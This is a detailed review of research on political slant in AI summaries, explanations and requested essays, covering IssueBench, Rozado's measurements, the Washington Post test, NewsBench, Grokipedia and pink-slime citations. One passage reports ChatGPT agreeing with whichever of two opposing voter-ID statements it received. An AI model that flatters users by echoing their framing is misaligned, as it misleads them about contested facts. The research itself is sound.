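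Xia and colleagues raise a version of this worry. Readers use emphasis and emotional tone to judge how important or urgent a journalist thinks something is, and open partisanship at least lets them see where the writer stands. If summaries of a partisan site and a wire service have the same even tone, readers lose a clue about which source to trust. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, try to preserve an article's moral framing in its summary rather than debias it. In automated tests and in ratings by crowd workers and experts, their method kept more of the framing without making the summaries worse overall.

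The case for moving to the centre is that many people just want to know what happened and read whichever article they have open. A loaded adjective doesn't help them. The two aims are partly compatible, because a summary can attribute a slant without adopting it. "The author argues that the tax cut rewards the rich" is faithful to a left-wing column and takes no side. Comet's sentence about Trump attributed the slant in this way, but Edge's did not. A scorer needs to recognise the difference. GPT-5.2 was instructed to ignore views that a text only quotes or describes, but a method that counts words or compares vectors would mark the attributed argument as slanted.

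Fisher and colleagues' point that moderate views are also political applies here. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* that being centrist is not the same as being unbiased. The uneven softening in the browser study is harder to defend than either policy, because a product that corrects praise for one party more often than praise for the other is neither faithful nor even-handed.

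### What debiasing achieved

The easiest remedy is to ask the model for a fair summary. Huang and colleagues tried four prompts on a medium-sized model from each of the three model families they studied. One told the model to summarise fairly, one told it to act as a fair summariser, one set out steps for representing each viewpoint, and one listed the political lean of every publisher. They scored the summaries on five measures: neutral tone, equal space for each side, a political mix that matched the sources, how many of the people and organisations in the articles appeared in the summary, and whether the summary kept the articles' attitude towards them.

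The step-by-step prompt gave the most consistent gains, while the other prompts helped some models and harmed others. Listing the publishers' leanings generally made the summaries worse. Prompting changed the first three measures but had little effect on attitudes towards named people. Coverage of people and organisations fell below its starting level in all three families. Leaving people out is a poor way to make a summary fair, even though it reduces the chances of treating someone unfairly.

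The largest model in each family was also used to pick the fairest of the summaries that the family had written. Llama's choices gave the sides more equal space, Qwen's made almost no difference, and Gemma's were worse on most measures. The measures also conflict. Without any debiasing, the largest Qwen model wrote the most neutral sentences of all 13 models, but its summaries differed most from the political mix of their sources.

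Liu and colleagues built neutrality into the training itself. Their model, NeutraSum, reads left, centre and right articles on the same event and learns to imitate summaries written by experts. During training it also pays a penalty when its text is more similar to one side's articles than to the other's:

$$L = \big|\,\mathrm{sim}(h_L, h_S) - \mathrm{sim}(h_R, h_S)\,\big|$$

Here $h_S$ is the vector for the summary, $h_L$ and $h_R$ are the vectors for left-wing and right-wing articles, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity. The penalty is zero when the two similarities are equal. An off-topic text that is equally dissimilar to both articles would also have zero penalty, so the model depends on the expert summaries to keep it on topic. NeutraSum's summaries contained less emotional language about their subjects than those of the models it was compared with. Liu and colleagues treat emotional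 language as the source of partisan bias, but an article written in calm language can still omit facts that hurt its side.

None of these scores measures whether readers find the result fairer. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had language models rewrite headlines from liberal media and showed them to conservatives. Changes to surface wording had no effect on human readers. When the models changed the ideological framing more substantially in a second experiment, conservatives found the headlines more trustworthy and complete and were more willing to engage with them. Liberals did not react against the new versions. This is a better result than most debiasing prompts achieve, but readers may also trust a headline more because it omits a true point they dislike.

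Feroz and Kunst had also tested the first set of headlines on readers simulated with six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5. All six responded strongly to surface edits that had no effect on human readers. A developer who tested a debiasing method only on other models would have concluded that these edits worked.

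## Slant in explanations of policy, elections and history

A chatbot has no single source article when it explains rent control, compares two Senate candidates or describes a strike in 1919, so auditors cannot measure its slant relative to a source's. They have instead used speeches in Congress, a tally of the arguments on each side, and Wikipedia as neutral baselines. Most found that the explanations lean left by US standards, but the size of the lean varies a great deal with the prompt and the scoring.

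### Four measurements of the same models

Every scoring method has weaknesses, so Rozado applied four methods to the same models: 20 assistants, six base models, and two experimental models with extra training on left-wing or right-wing text. The newest assistants, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so the ranking is out of date, but the design is still useful.

Each model wrote 30 recommendations on each of 27 policy topics and 15 comments on each public figure. The prompts named no political side. One prompt began "Discuss ways in which the U.S. could refine its policies concerning", followed by the topic.

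The first measurement is the comparison with each party's typical phrases in Congress. To choose the phrases, Rozado scored every two-word phrase in congressional speeches from 2010 to 2022:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(r\,\bar d-d\,\bar r)^2}{(r+d)(\bar r+\bar d)(r+\bar r)(d+\bar d)}$$

Here $r$ and $d$ are the number of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and $\bar r$ and $\bar d$ are the counts of all their other phrases. The score is zero if the phrase makes up the same share of both parties' speech. Rozado then dropped phrases that rarely appear in the New York Times. This removes the procedural language of Congress, but it may also remove some Republican phrases.

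All 20 assistants wrote more like Democrats than like Republicans. The base models did too, but much less. The measurement doesn't use a model as a judge, so a slanted judge cannot explain the result.

Vocabulary is a poor guide to what a text proposes, however, so Rozado also used GPT-4o mini to label the stance of each assistant's recommendations. The labels were predominantly left-leaning for every assistant. The wording of the request may explain part of this, because asking how the US could refine its housing policy tends to produce a list of things the government could do, and a recommendation to do less would be a slightly odd answer. Asking which housing programmes to cut would be a good check.

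The comments on public figures can reveal favouritism towards people, which policy texts mostly can't. GPT-4o mini rated the assistants' comments as more positive about left-of-centre figures than about right-of-centre ones. But the method doesn't account for what the figures did. An accurate account of a politician who resigned over a scandal will probably score as negative, and such cases cancel out only if both sides have about equally many.

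Finally, Rozado gave every model three political questionnaires, ten times each. The assistants scored left of centre on both the economic and the social axis. The base models scored near the centre, although their texts had leaned mildly left. The base models often answered incoherently, and random answers average out near the centre. The questionnaires mainly make the results comparable with older research.

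To combine the four results, Rozado put them on a common scale and averaged them. If $x_{mk}$ is the score of model $m$ on measurement $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that measurement across models, the combined score is

$$Z_m=\frac14\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{x_{mk}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

This makes it possible to add phrase frequencies to questionnaire points, but it also sets zero at the average model's score. If every model shifted equally far to the left, the combined scores would not change. The combined scores can therefore rank the models, but the evidence that the assistants lean left has to come from the four separate results.

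Those results are also not fully independent, because the phrase count uses the same recommendations and comments that GPT-4o mini labelled. An odd set of prompts would therefore distort three of the four measurements. In the combined ranking, a small Gemma model and an early version of Grok were the least biased, and two Gemini 1.5 models were the most biased. Rozado notes that a different mix of methods might produce a different order.

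### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

By June 2026, Gemini was at the other end of the ranking in a test for the Washington Post. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, asked the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other chatbots more than two dozen questions on topics such as the death penalty and the electoral college. The questions came from Dartmouth and Stanford researchers who had studied how Americans perceive slant.

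The Post queried the models through the companies' developer interfaces. Its system prompt limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level and barred the first person and a title for "the essay". The Dartmouth and Stanford researchers had used the same prompt but allowed longer answers. A reporter read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. The Post also asked every question five times and used a small OpenAI model to classify those answers. The model's labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the shares of answers in each category stayed fairly stable.

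GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. For example, it endorsed single-payer health care and higher taxes on the wealthy. DeepSeek's model gave only left-leaning arguments almost as often. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its wholly left-leaning answers still outnumbered them. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

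OpenAI told the Post it could not replicate the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that people don't use Claude this way and that Claude normally has more room for context. The objection about length is serious, because an answer that covers both sides in 30 words has about 15 for each.

A critic of the test reran it on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, got similar results with the Post's prompt, and then removed its restrictions step by step. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell each time:

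| Set-up | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No system prompt | 34% | 9% |
| No system prompt, fringe questions removed | 16% | 0% |

The critic removed each sentence of the system prompt separately. The ban on a title seemed to matter more than the reading level, possibly because the word "essay" invites an argument for one side, but the difference was within the margin of error.

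The last row includes only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. One excluded question was whether the US should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Most Republicans would not say yes, but an answer that argued only against conquest counted as left-leaning. Gemini was the only model that offered an argument for conquest, so it counted as balanced when sides were tallied, even though hardly any voter in either party would ask for that balance.

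The tally can also hide slant, because an answer that mentions a conservative objection but still recommends the progressive policy counts as "both sides". To catch such cases, the critic had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescore the answers to the remaining questions. They found at least some preference for the left in 73% of GPT-5.5's answers, although only 21% failed to treat right-leaning arguments seriously. Of Claude's answers, 29.5% showed a preference for the left, and all of those still treated right-leaning arguments seriously.

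A second rescoring rated the overall political position of each answer. It put 67% of GPT-5.5's answers left of centre, but only 10.5% were solidly left. It rated 81% of Claude's answers even-handed, 16% centre-left and none further left.

One weakness of the rescoring is that the judges came from the same two companies as the models they judged, but it still fits the evidence better than the Post's headline figure. GPT-5.5 usually mentions both sides when it has room, and then tends to favour the left a little. The 80% figure may be a fair warning about very short answers, but it is a poor estimate of the slant in a normal conversation.

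In a much larger test in the spring of 2026, the company Forum AI evaluated 12,542 answers from four chatbots to questions about the news (*Introducing NewsBench*). Almost a quarter failed its neutrality check. ChatGPT's failures leaned left 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's five times, while Grok's leaned right four times as often as left. These ratios describe only the failed answers. A chatbot with 16 left-leaning failures and one right-leaning failure in a thousand answers is much less slanted than one with 160 and ten, but has the same ratio.

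Forum AI also tested two prompts, one stating that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. Claude and Gemini discussed both statements without endorsing either. Grok took the conservative position both times. ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it received, which flatters the user but favors neither political side. Forum AI's judges are also models, and they matched the consensus of its expert panel 86% of the time. Anthropic told The Straits Times that it would like to review the underlying data (*Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*).

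Grok's rightward lean here seems to contradict the Post's result. The tests used different questions and definitions of slant, and the Post replaced the usual system prompt with its own. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

### Readers as a measuring instrument

Accounts of historical events leave even more room for slant, because readers don't expect them to list the arguments for each side. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) looked for slant in such accounts by measuring their effect on readers.

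The researchers recruited 1,912 people who resembled the US population on several characteristics. Everyone read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a series of student protests in 1968 for courses on the histories and cultures of people of colour. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read Wikipedia summaries, default GPT-4o summaries, or GPT-4o summaries with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

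Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summaries | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 |

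Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before they read anything, so any later difference larger than chance would explain must come from the texts. Researchers don't have to decide which sentences are slanted, and they can detect an omission that a word count would miss. The two steered versions show how large a deliberate slant would be. Compared with them, the default text was about half as liberal as the one GPT-4o wrote when steered to be liberal.

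The shift of 0.10 is small, equivalent to one reader in ten moving a single point on the scale while the rest did not move. It was statistically significant for the whole sample, but the default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives considered separately, and a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each group. These findings don't contradict each other, because small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but the result is not strong enough to rely on heavily until someone repeats it.

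Both events were also left-wing protests, so a model that describes every event favorably would look liberal. Shu and colleagues partly address this problem by showing that GPT-4o's default summaries also tended to have a liberal framing when the subject was an anti-union protest or an anti-Black race riot. However, they did not test how readers react to those summaries.

A harder problem is that a text can change readers' opinions by informing them better, not only by being slanted. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same team, found that people scored higher on knowledge tests after reading AI summaries than after reading Wikipedia articles. Someone who learns more about why the Seattle workers went on strike may become more sympathetic to strikes, even if both accounts are equally fair. The experiment on opinions can't separate the effect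 of slant from the effect of clarity. It would be useful to add events where learning more would be expected to move readers to the right.

### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

Using Wikipedia as the neutral baseline is also open to dispute. Partly for that reason, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, a rival encyclopedia written by Grok, in October 2025. It provides a large body of Grok's default text on the same subjects as Wikipedia's human-written articles.

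For the July 2026 audit *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, researchers at Ghent University collected both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. Four language models rated every article from −2 (biased against the politician) to +2 (biased in the politician's favour). On average, a model rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles and 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles as biased in one direction or the other.

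Those two percentages have little meaning on their own, because the judges differed enormously in strictness. The share of articles that each judge rated neutral was:

| Judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 70% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 90% |

Claude rated most of Wikipedia's articles on politicians as biased, while DeepSeek rated hardly any of them that way. But all four models used as judges rated Wikipedia's articles neutral more often than Grok's. This result is hard to attribute to models favouring their own writing, since Grok was one of the judges.

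To find the political direction of any slant, the researchers assigned each politician their party's scores from political scientists on nine dimensions, such as economic policy and LGBT equality. They then estimated how the ratings changed along each dimension with the others held constant. In Grokipedia, politicians from parties one standard deviation further right on economics got ratings 0.22 points more favourable. Wikipedia had no significant economic lean. Politicians from parties more supportive of LGBT equality got slightly less favourable ratings in Grokipedia (−0.10) and slightly more favourable ones in Wikipedia (+0.08). Together, the nine dimensions explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings, compared with 6% in Wikipedia's.

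A judge may favour left-wing politicians in general, so the researchers also subtracted its rating of the Grokipedia article from its rating of the Wikipedia article on the same person. This removes any favouritism that applies equally to both texts. The economic gap was just as large. Article length could also affect the ratings, because a longer article has more sentences that a judge could object to. That might make one encyclopedia look more biased overall, but it would not explain why the bias varies with the politician's economic views. Nobody has yet checked the judges' ratings against those of human readers.

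This is some of the clearest evidence that text by language models does not always lean left. But it does not show how Grok writes by default, because xAI has not explained how it instructs the model to produce the articles.

The articles' references provide another measure. *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 17,790 pairs of articles on all kinds of subjects, using an earlier version of Grokipedia. About a third of the Grokipedia articles were near copies of Wikipedia's. The rest differed substantially and, on average, cited news outlets further to the right, most noticeably on religion and history. But many cited outlets further to the left, and the most-cited outlets were still mostly left-leaning. Grokipedia had 20 references per thousand words, against 35 in Wikipedia.

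Each outlet's score was based on the politics of its social media audience. The scores are only a rough guide to slant, because an article can cite a left-leaning newspaper for a date or a vote count, or to disagree with it.

### Slant through the choice of sources

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer and add text from the pages they find to the model's prompt. If those pages are slanted, the model's explanation can be slanted too, even if the model adds nothing of its own. Measured against its sources, the explanation would score zero for slant, as a faithful summary of a slanted article does, but the user didn't choose those sources and may not look at them.

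Before the 2026 midterm elections, the news-rating company NewsGuard tested seven chatbots using "pink slime" sites, which look like independent local newspapers but have hidden partisan backers. Its analysts picked six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and asked the chatbots about candidates and issues that the sites had recently covered. They published the audit in Politico magazine on September 25, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the main results.

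Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites, and 7.7% cited nothing else in their text. ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in seven of 24 (29.2%). With only 24 answers per chatbot, the smaller differences among the other chatbots could easily be due to chance. Only one answer mentioned that a cited site was partisan.

The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts think this gap may have more to do with how often the sites publish than with a political lean, because the progressive sites post far more. A search system with no political preference would still return more of their pages. The result is the same for readers either way, but developers would need a different remedy, since retraining the model would not change what the search finds.

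The 48.2% also doesn't estimate how often voters see such sites, because NewsGuard chose its questions from the sites' own coverage. Its audit shows what happens when pink slime is available on a topic, and many election questions will have no such coverage. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells reliability ratings for news sources.

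A test by the US broadcaster NPR shows how such a source can affect an answer. For *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), its reporters asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, with the "Most detailed published affordability plan". It linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site with 16 articles, all about McCann. ChatGPT cited this site or one of its sister sites in 19 answers, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026).

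The statement about McCann's plan may be true. The slant comes from selection, since a candidate whose supporters publish a lot of easily found text will seem to have more to offer than one whose supporters don't. This doesn't favour Democrats in principle, because Republican groups could do the same.

Removing disreputable sites would not be enough to balance the sources. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study of models that searched the web to check claims. Nearly 99% of the sources the models cited had a credible rating from NewsGuard, but the mix still leaned left. If the more reliable outlets on a topic also lean left, a developer has to choose between balance and reliability, and cannot settle that choice with an audit.

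When chatbots rely on a few sites, the slant of those sites matters more. States United, a US group that works on election integrity, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers to election questions in six states. In 2026, Wikipedia accounted for more than 12% of all the links and was the main source for questions about candidates. Any slant in its articles on politicians will therefore reach many people who never open them. The same could happen with Grokipedia, which some chatbots already cite.

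The mix of sources can also change quickly. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that 78% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works before the midterms, but none did about a week after the election. Democracy Works is an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into the product.

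## Slant in essays, articles and other writing on request

Someone who asks a chatbot for an essay on capitalism chooses the topic and format but leaves the argument to the model. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) built *IssueBench*, a set of 2.49 million writing requests, to measure which side models take in such texts. They tested eight models in November 2024 and added Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-v3 in July 2025. All ten are out of date, but other researchers have since used the method on newer models and in other languages.

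### How IssueBench works

Röttger and colleagues started with 1.77 million opening messages that real users had sent to chatbots. They removed messages that were not in English or were clearly unrelated to politics, then had GPT-4 pick out the political ones, which left about 32,100. A program grouped similar messages, and the researchers named one issue for each of 212 usable groups. The issues range from marijuana legalization to the Yugoslav Wars.

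About 8,700 of the political messages asked for a piece of writing. Four graduate students turned them into templates by replacing the issue with a blank and deleting any words that favoured a side. They kept the users' spelling mistakes, so one template asks for a "poeem". This produced 3,916 different templates. Each issue also has a neutral, a positive and a negative framing, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining everything gives

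$$3{,}916 \times 212 \times 3 = 2{,}490{,}576$$

prompts. To save computing time, the researchers used only 1,000 of the templates in their tests, which still meant 636,000 prompts per model.

A model judge, Llama 3.1 70B, then labelled the stance of every text as "only pro", "mostly pro", "neutral/ambivalent", "mostly con" or "only con", or marked it as a refusal. "Mostly" means that the text overwhelmingly favours one side but briefly mentions the other.

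Two of the researchers labelled 500 texts by hand and disagreed on only 14. The judge's labels matched the human labels for 77% of the texts. The lead author later labelled another 900 texts from the actual results, and agreement was again 77%. Most of the errors were confusions between "only" and "mostly". Merging those labels raises the judge's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives each label equal weight, from 0.77 to 0.88.

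The errors that matter most for measuring slant are rarer. Among the 900 texts, the judge confused a supportive text with an opposing one five times. It labelled 34 balanced texts as one-sided and 34 one-sided texts as balanced, so these errors should roughly cancel out in the totals. They were less even in the first 500 texts, which came from a pilot study, where the judge labelled 39 balanced texts as one-sided and 11 one-sided texts as balanced. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the ten models tested, but the human checks make this less of a concern.

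### Default stances

Röttger and colleagues say that a model has a clear stance on an issue if at least 50% of its texts on the neutral framing get the same label. By this definition, every model had a clear stance on at least 156 of the 212 issues (74%), and GPT-4o-mini had the most, with 180 (85%).

This result is easy to misread because "neutral/ambivalent" also counts as a stance. The table breaks down the counts for the largest model from each family.

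| Model | Pro | Neutral | Con | No majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58 | 62 | 40 | 52 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 62 | 76 | 33 | 41 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 67 | 65 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 50 | 63 | 46 | 53 |
| Grok-3-mini | 59 | 78 | 37 | 38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 69 | 44 | 32 |

Each of the ten models was one-sided by default on 91 to 111 issues, or 43% to 52% of the list. That is still a lot for requests that named no side. It may also be an undercount, because an issue on which a model's texts were 45% "only pro" and 45% "mostly pro" would have no majority label and so would not be counted.

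GPT-4o-mini was most consistently negative about domestic violence, the Holocaust and racism. It was most consistently balanced on issues such as the ethics of abortion and the societal impact of AI. The issues it supported most consistently included helping the homeless, gender diversity, reducing carbon emissions and using gender-inclusive language. Few people oppose helping the homeless, but Americans are divided on gender-inclusive language.

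The wording of the issues may explain some of this pattern. A writer given "the ethics of abortion" is likely to cover two sides, while a writer given "the reduction of carbon emissions", which names a goal, is likely to explain why that goal is worthwhile. But wording can't explain all of it, because all the models leaned against the death penalty when the issue was "the ethics of the death penalty".

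### Whether neutral prompts are neutral

Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, tested how much the way prompts are constructed affects the result. He put his own neutral phrases for six topics into templates and compared the resulting prompts with ones that Claude Opus 4.8 had written to imitate real users' messages. Three model judges then scored GPT 5.4 mini's answers from −2 to +2, where zero is neutral.

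The same model scored very differently with the two kinds of prompt. Its writing on climate change scored −1.56 with templates, a strong lean towards climate action, and −0.06 with the imitated messages. On the war in Ukraine, it scored +1.36 (pro-Ukraine) with templates and +0.02 with the imitated messages. Chalkidis also tested requests for information and opinions. Across all the neutral prompts, the average distance from zero was 0.48 with templates and 0.07 without them. Climate change and Ukraine accounted for 85% of the gap between the two methods.

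Chalkidis blames the phrases that fill the blank, because they have to name the issue in a form that fits every template. His phrase for climate change was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which can easily be read as assuming a response is needed. Human raters also found the templated prompts less realistic. When they compared one prompt of each kind, they ranked the templated writing request first 27% of the time, the imitated one 38% and the real one 35%.

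This is a serious criticism of templates, but it doesn't show that the defaults in IssueBench are unreal. The phrases were Chalkidis's own, and many of those in IssueBench are simpler. The imitated messages were also meant to sound even-handed, and an even-handed request may itself lead a model to write a balanced text. A student who types only "essay on climate change" might get something in between. The measured default is best treated as a property of both the model and the wording of the request.

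### When the user asks for one side

Röttger and colleagues define "distorted stance" as a model's consistent failure to take the side the user requested. Outright failure was fairly rare. GPT-4o-mini followed the instruction on 167 of 212 issues with the positive framing (79%) and on 197 with the negative framing (93%). The least steerable models, Qwen-2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B, followed it about 58% of the time.

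These percentages overstate how often the models resisted the requested side, because an issue again received a label only if a majority of its texts shared it. With the positive framing, GPT-4o-mini produced a majority of neutral texts, opposing texts or refusals on only 12 issues. On another 33 issues, no label reached 50%, and many of those texts may have been on the requested side.

Hedging was much more common. On 77 issues with the positive framing (36%) and 86 with the negative one (41%), most of GPT-4o-mini's texts took the requested side but mentioned the other. Röttger and colleagues count this as a subtle distortion because the user didn't ask for opposing views. That seems too strict for essays, where teachers often expect a paragraph on counterarguments, though counterarguments would be a nuisance in a slogan or a short campaign speech. Showing whether a model hedges one party's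 case more than the other's requires comparing requests for opposing sides.

The default stance also predicted how steerable a model was. The more often a model praised something by default, the less often it tended to write a purely negative text about it on request. Röttger and colleagues calculated, for each issue, the share of neutral prompts that led to "only pro" texts and the share of negative prompts that led to "only con" texts, and found a correlation of −0.58 between the two. This covers all 212 issues, including ones like helping the homeless, where a model might struggle to find arguments against. A separate figure for contested issues would be useful.

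Chalkidis's results suggest that a model can write neutrally by default and still treat the two sides unequally when prompts favour one of them. With the imitated messages, GPT 5.4 mini's default writing on immigration scored zero. Its writing scored −1.82, close to the limit of −2, when the prompts favoured more open immigration, but only +0.85 when they favoured restrictions. On climate change, it scored −1.98 for urgent action and +1.00 for the opposite side. Part of these gaps may come from the prompts, because Chalkidis told Claude to make the two sides equally forceful but did not check whether it had.

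### Comparison with Democratic and Republican voters

A stance on an issue does not by itself show a partisan lean. To connect the two, Röttger and colleagues used iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer yes or no to political questions. Twenty of its questions matched issues in IssueBench.

For each issue, they subtracted the share of a party's voters who oppose it from the share who support it. The result runs from −1 (everyone opposed) to +1 (everyone in favour). On legalizing same-sex marriage, they give the example of 94% of Democrats in favour and 6% against:

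$$0.94 - 0.06 = +0.88$$

Elsewhere they give the Democratic score as +0.96, a difference too small to change the comparison. Republicans scored −0.24 (38% in favour minus 62% against). The models' scores, calculated the same way but counting texts instead of voters, were between +0.91 and +0.95. The models were therefore less than 0.1 away from Democrats on this issue and more than 1.1 away from Republicans.

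The overall distance between a model and a party is the average gap over the 20 issues:

$$d = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} |m_i - v_i|$$

Here $m_i$ is the model's score on issue $i$ and $v_i$ is the score of the party's voters. The models' average distance was 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans, and they were closer to Democrats on all but three issues. Grok-3-mini was also closer to Democrats, with distances of 0.27 and 0.72. The models were 0.33 to 0.42 from US voters as a whole, which is farther than they were from Democrats.

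However, a neutral model would not necessarily be equally distant from the two parties on this measure. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score zero on every issue, so its distance from a party would depend only on how united that party's voters are. On same-sex marriage, it would be much closer to Republicans than to Democrats. This doesn't explain away the result, since the models' texts on same-sex marriage were overwhelmingly supportive, but it makes the size of the gap hard to interpret.

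The measure can also hide stances that match neither party. Democrats on iSideWith were almost evenly split on the death penalty, with a score of −0.04, while the models scored about −0.5. On eight of the 20 issues, the models were more extreme than the voters of either party, usually in the progressive direction.

Röttger and colleagues warn that the 20 issues, which are those that appeared on both lists, may not represent US politics as a whole. People who volunteer for a political website probably have stronger and more predictable opinions than most voters. The result is good evidence that models of late 2024 and mid-2025 wrote more like Democrats on well-known divisive issues. It provides little evidence about tax or trade policy, or about the models people use now.

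### How similar the models were

Röttger and colleagues also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the mix of stance labels that each pair of models produced on each neutral issue. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the average over all issues was below 0.01 for models of the same family and below 0.03 for every pair. They call this an extremely high degree of similarity. The similarity is high, but the scale makes it look higher than it is. A model that supported a policy in 50% of its texts and opposed it in the rest would have a divergence of only 0.03 from one that supported it in 70% and opposed it in the rest.

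The models also made similar arguments. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared human and model essays on 195 debates from the New York Times. Within a debate, 65.3% of the main arguments in the human essays were unique, compared with 3.4% in the models' default essays. A user who asks several chatbots for their opinions may therefore get much the same argument from each.

The IssueBench models differed most on two issues, both about Chinese politics. Qwen and DeepSeek, both developed in China, often wrote neutrally about internet restrictions there, while the other models were clearly negative. To study such differences, Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, translated 100 of the IssueBench templates into Chinese and combined them with 30 issues about the US and 30 about China. They tested two American and two Chinese models.

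Switching from English to Chinese changed the texts more than switching from an American to a Chinese model. The share of texts that were mostly or only positive on the China issues rose from 16% in English to 38% in Chinese for DeepSeek, and from 11% to 31% for GPT-4o-mini. On the US issues, DeepSeek and Qwen wrote more negatively in Chinese than in English, while the two American models did not. IssueBench's finding that models resemble each other is therefore limited to English prompts on a list with few questions about China.

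### The Swedish election study

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. They took 97 policy propositions from three popular Swedish voting guides and added ten of their own. They combined these 107 propositions with 77 translated templates and three framings, which gave 24,717 Swedish prompts for each of six current models. The table shows the number of propositions on which each label reached 50% with the neutral framing.

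| Model | Only pro | Mostly pro | Neutral | No majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 5 | 77 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 0 | 43 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 0 | 31 | 55 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 0 | 22 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 0 | 11 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 0 | 9 | 48 |

GPT wrote mostly balanced texts, while Grok was the most likely to support a proposition without reservation. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposition.

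"Pro" only means that the text agrees with the proposition as worded. Some propositions come from the left, such as introducing a wealth tax, and others from the right, such as lowering income tax, so a model that supported all 107 would have no consistent politics. The number of "pro" majorities therefore doesn't show that Grok has the strongest political lean or GPT the weakest.

The prompts also encouraged agreement. The "neutral" version of one request was for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, so a supportive essay was the natural response. GPT's balanced texts may partly reflect a reluctance to follow the prompt. *Argument Collapse* found a milder tendency to agree in English, where models' default essays supported the proposition 56.1% of the time, compared with 49.7% for human essays.

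To detect a political lean, one has to compare propositions that point in opposite directions. Bruinsma and colleagues score each text from +2 (only pro) to −2 (only con) and take the average, leaving out refusals. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts that were only supportive, one mostly supportive, 25 neutral, 17 mostly opposed and 20 only opposed:

$$\frac{2(11) + 1(1) + 0(25) - 1(17) - 2(20)}{74} = -0.46$$

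Grok scored +1.92 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. Opposing the third-gender reform and supporting the repeal are both conservative positions, so Grok's scores on the two indicate a conservative lean. The other five models averaged +0.83 on the third gender and +0.79 on the repeal. They supported a progressive proposition and a conservative one about equally, which looks more like agreeing with the prompt than like a view on gender.

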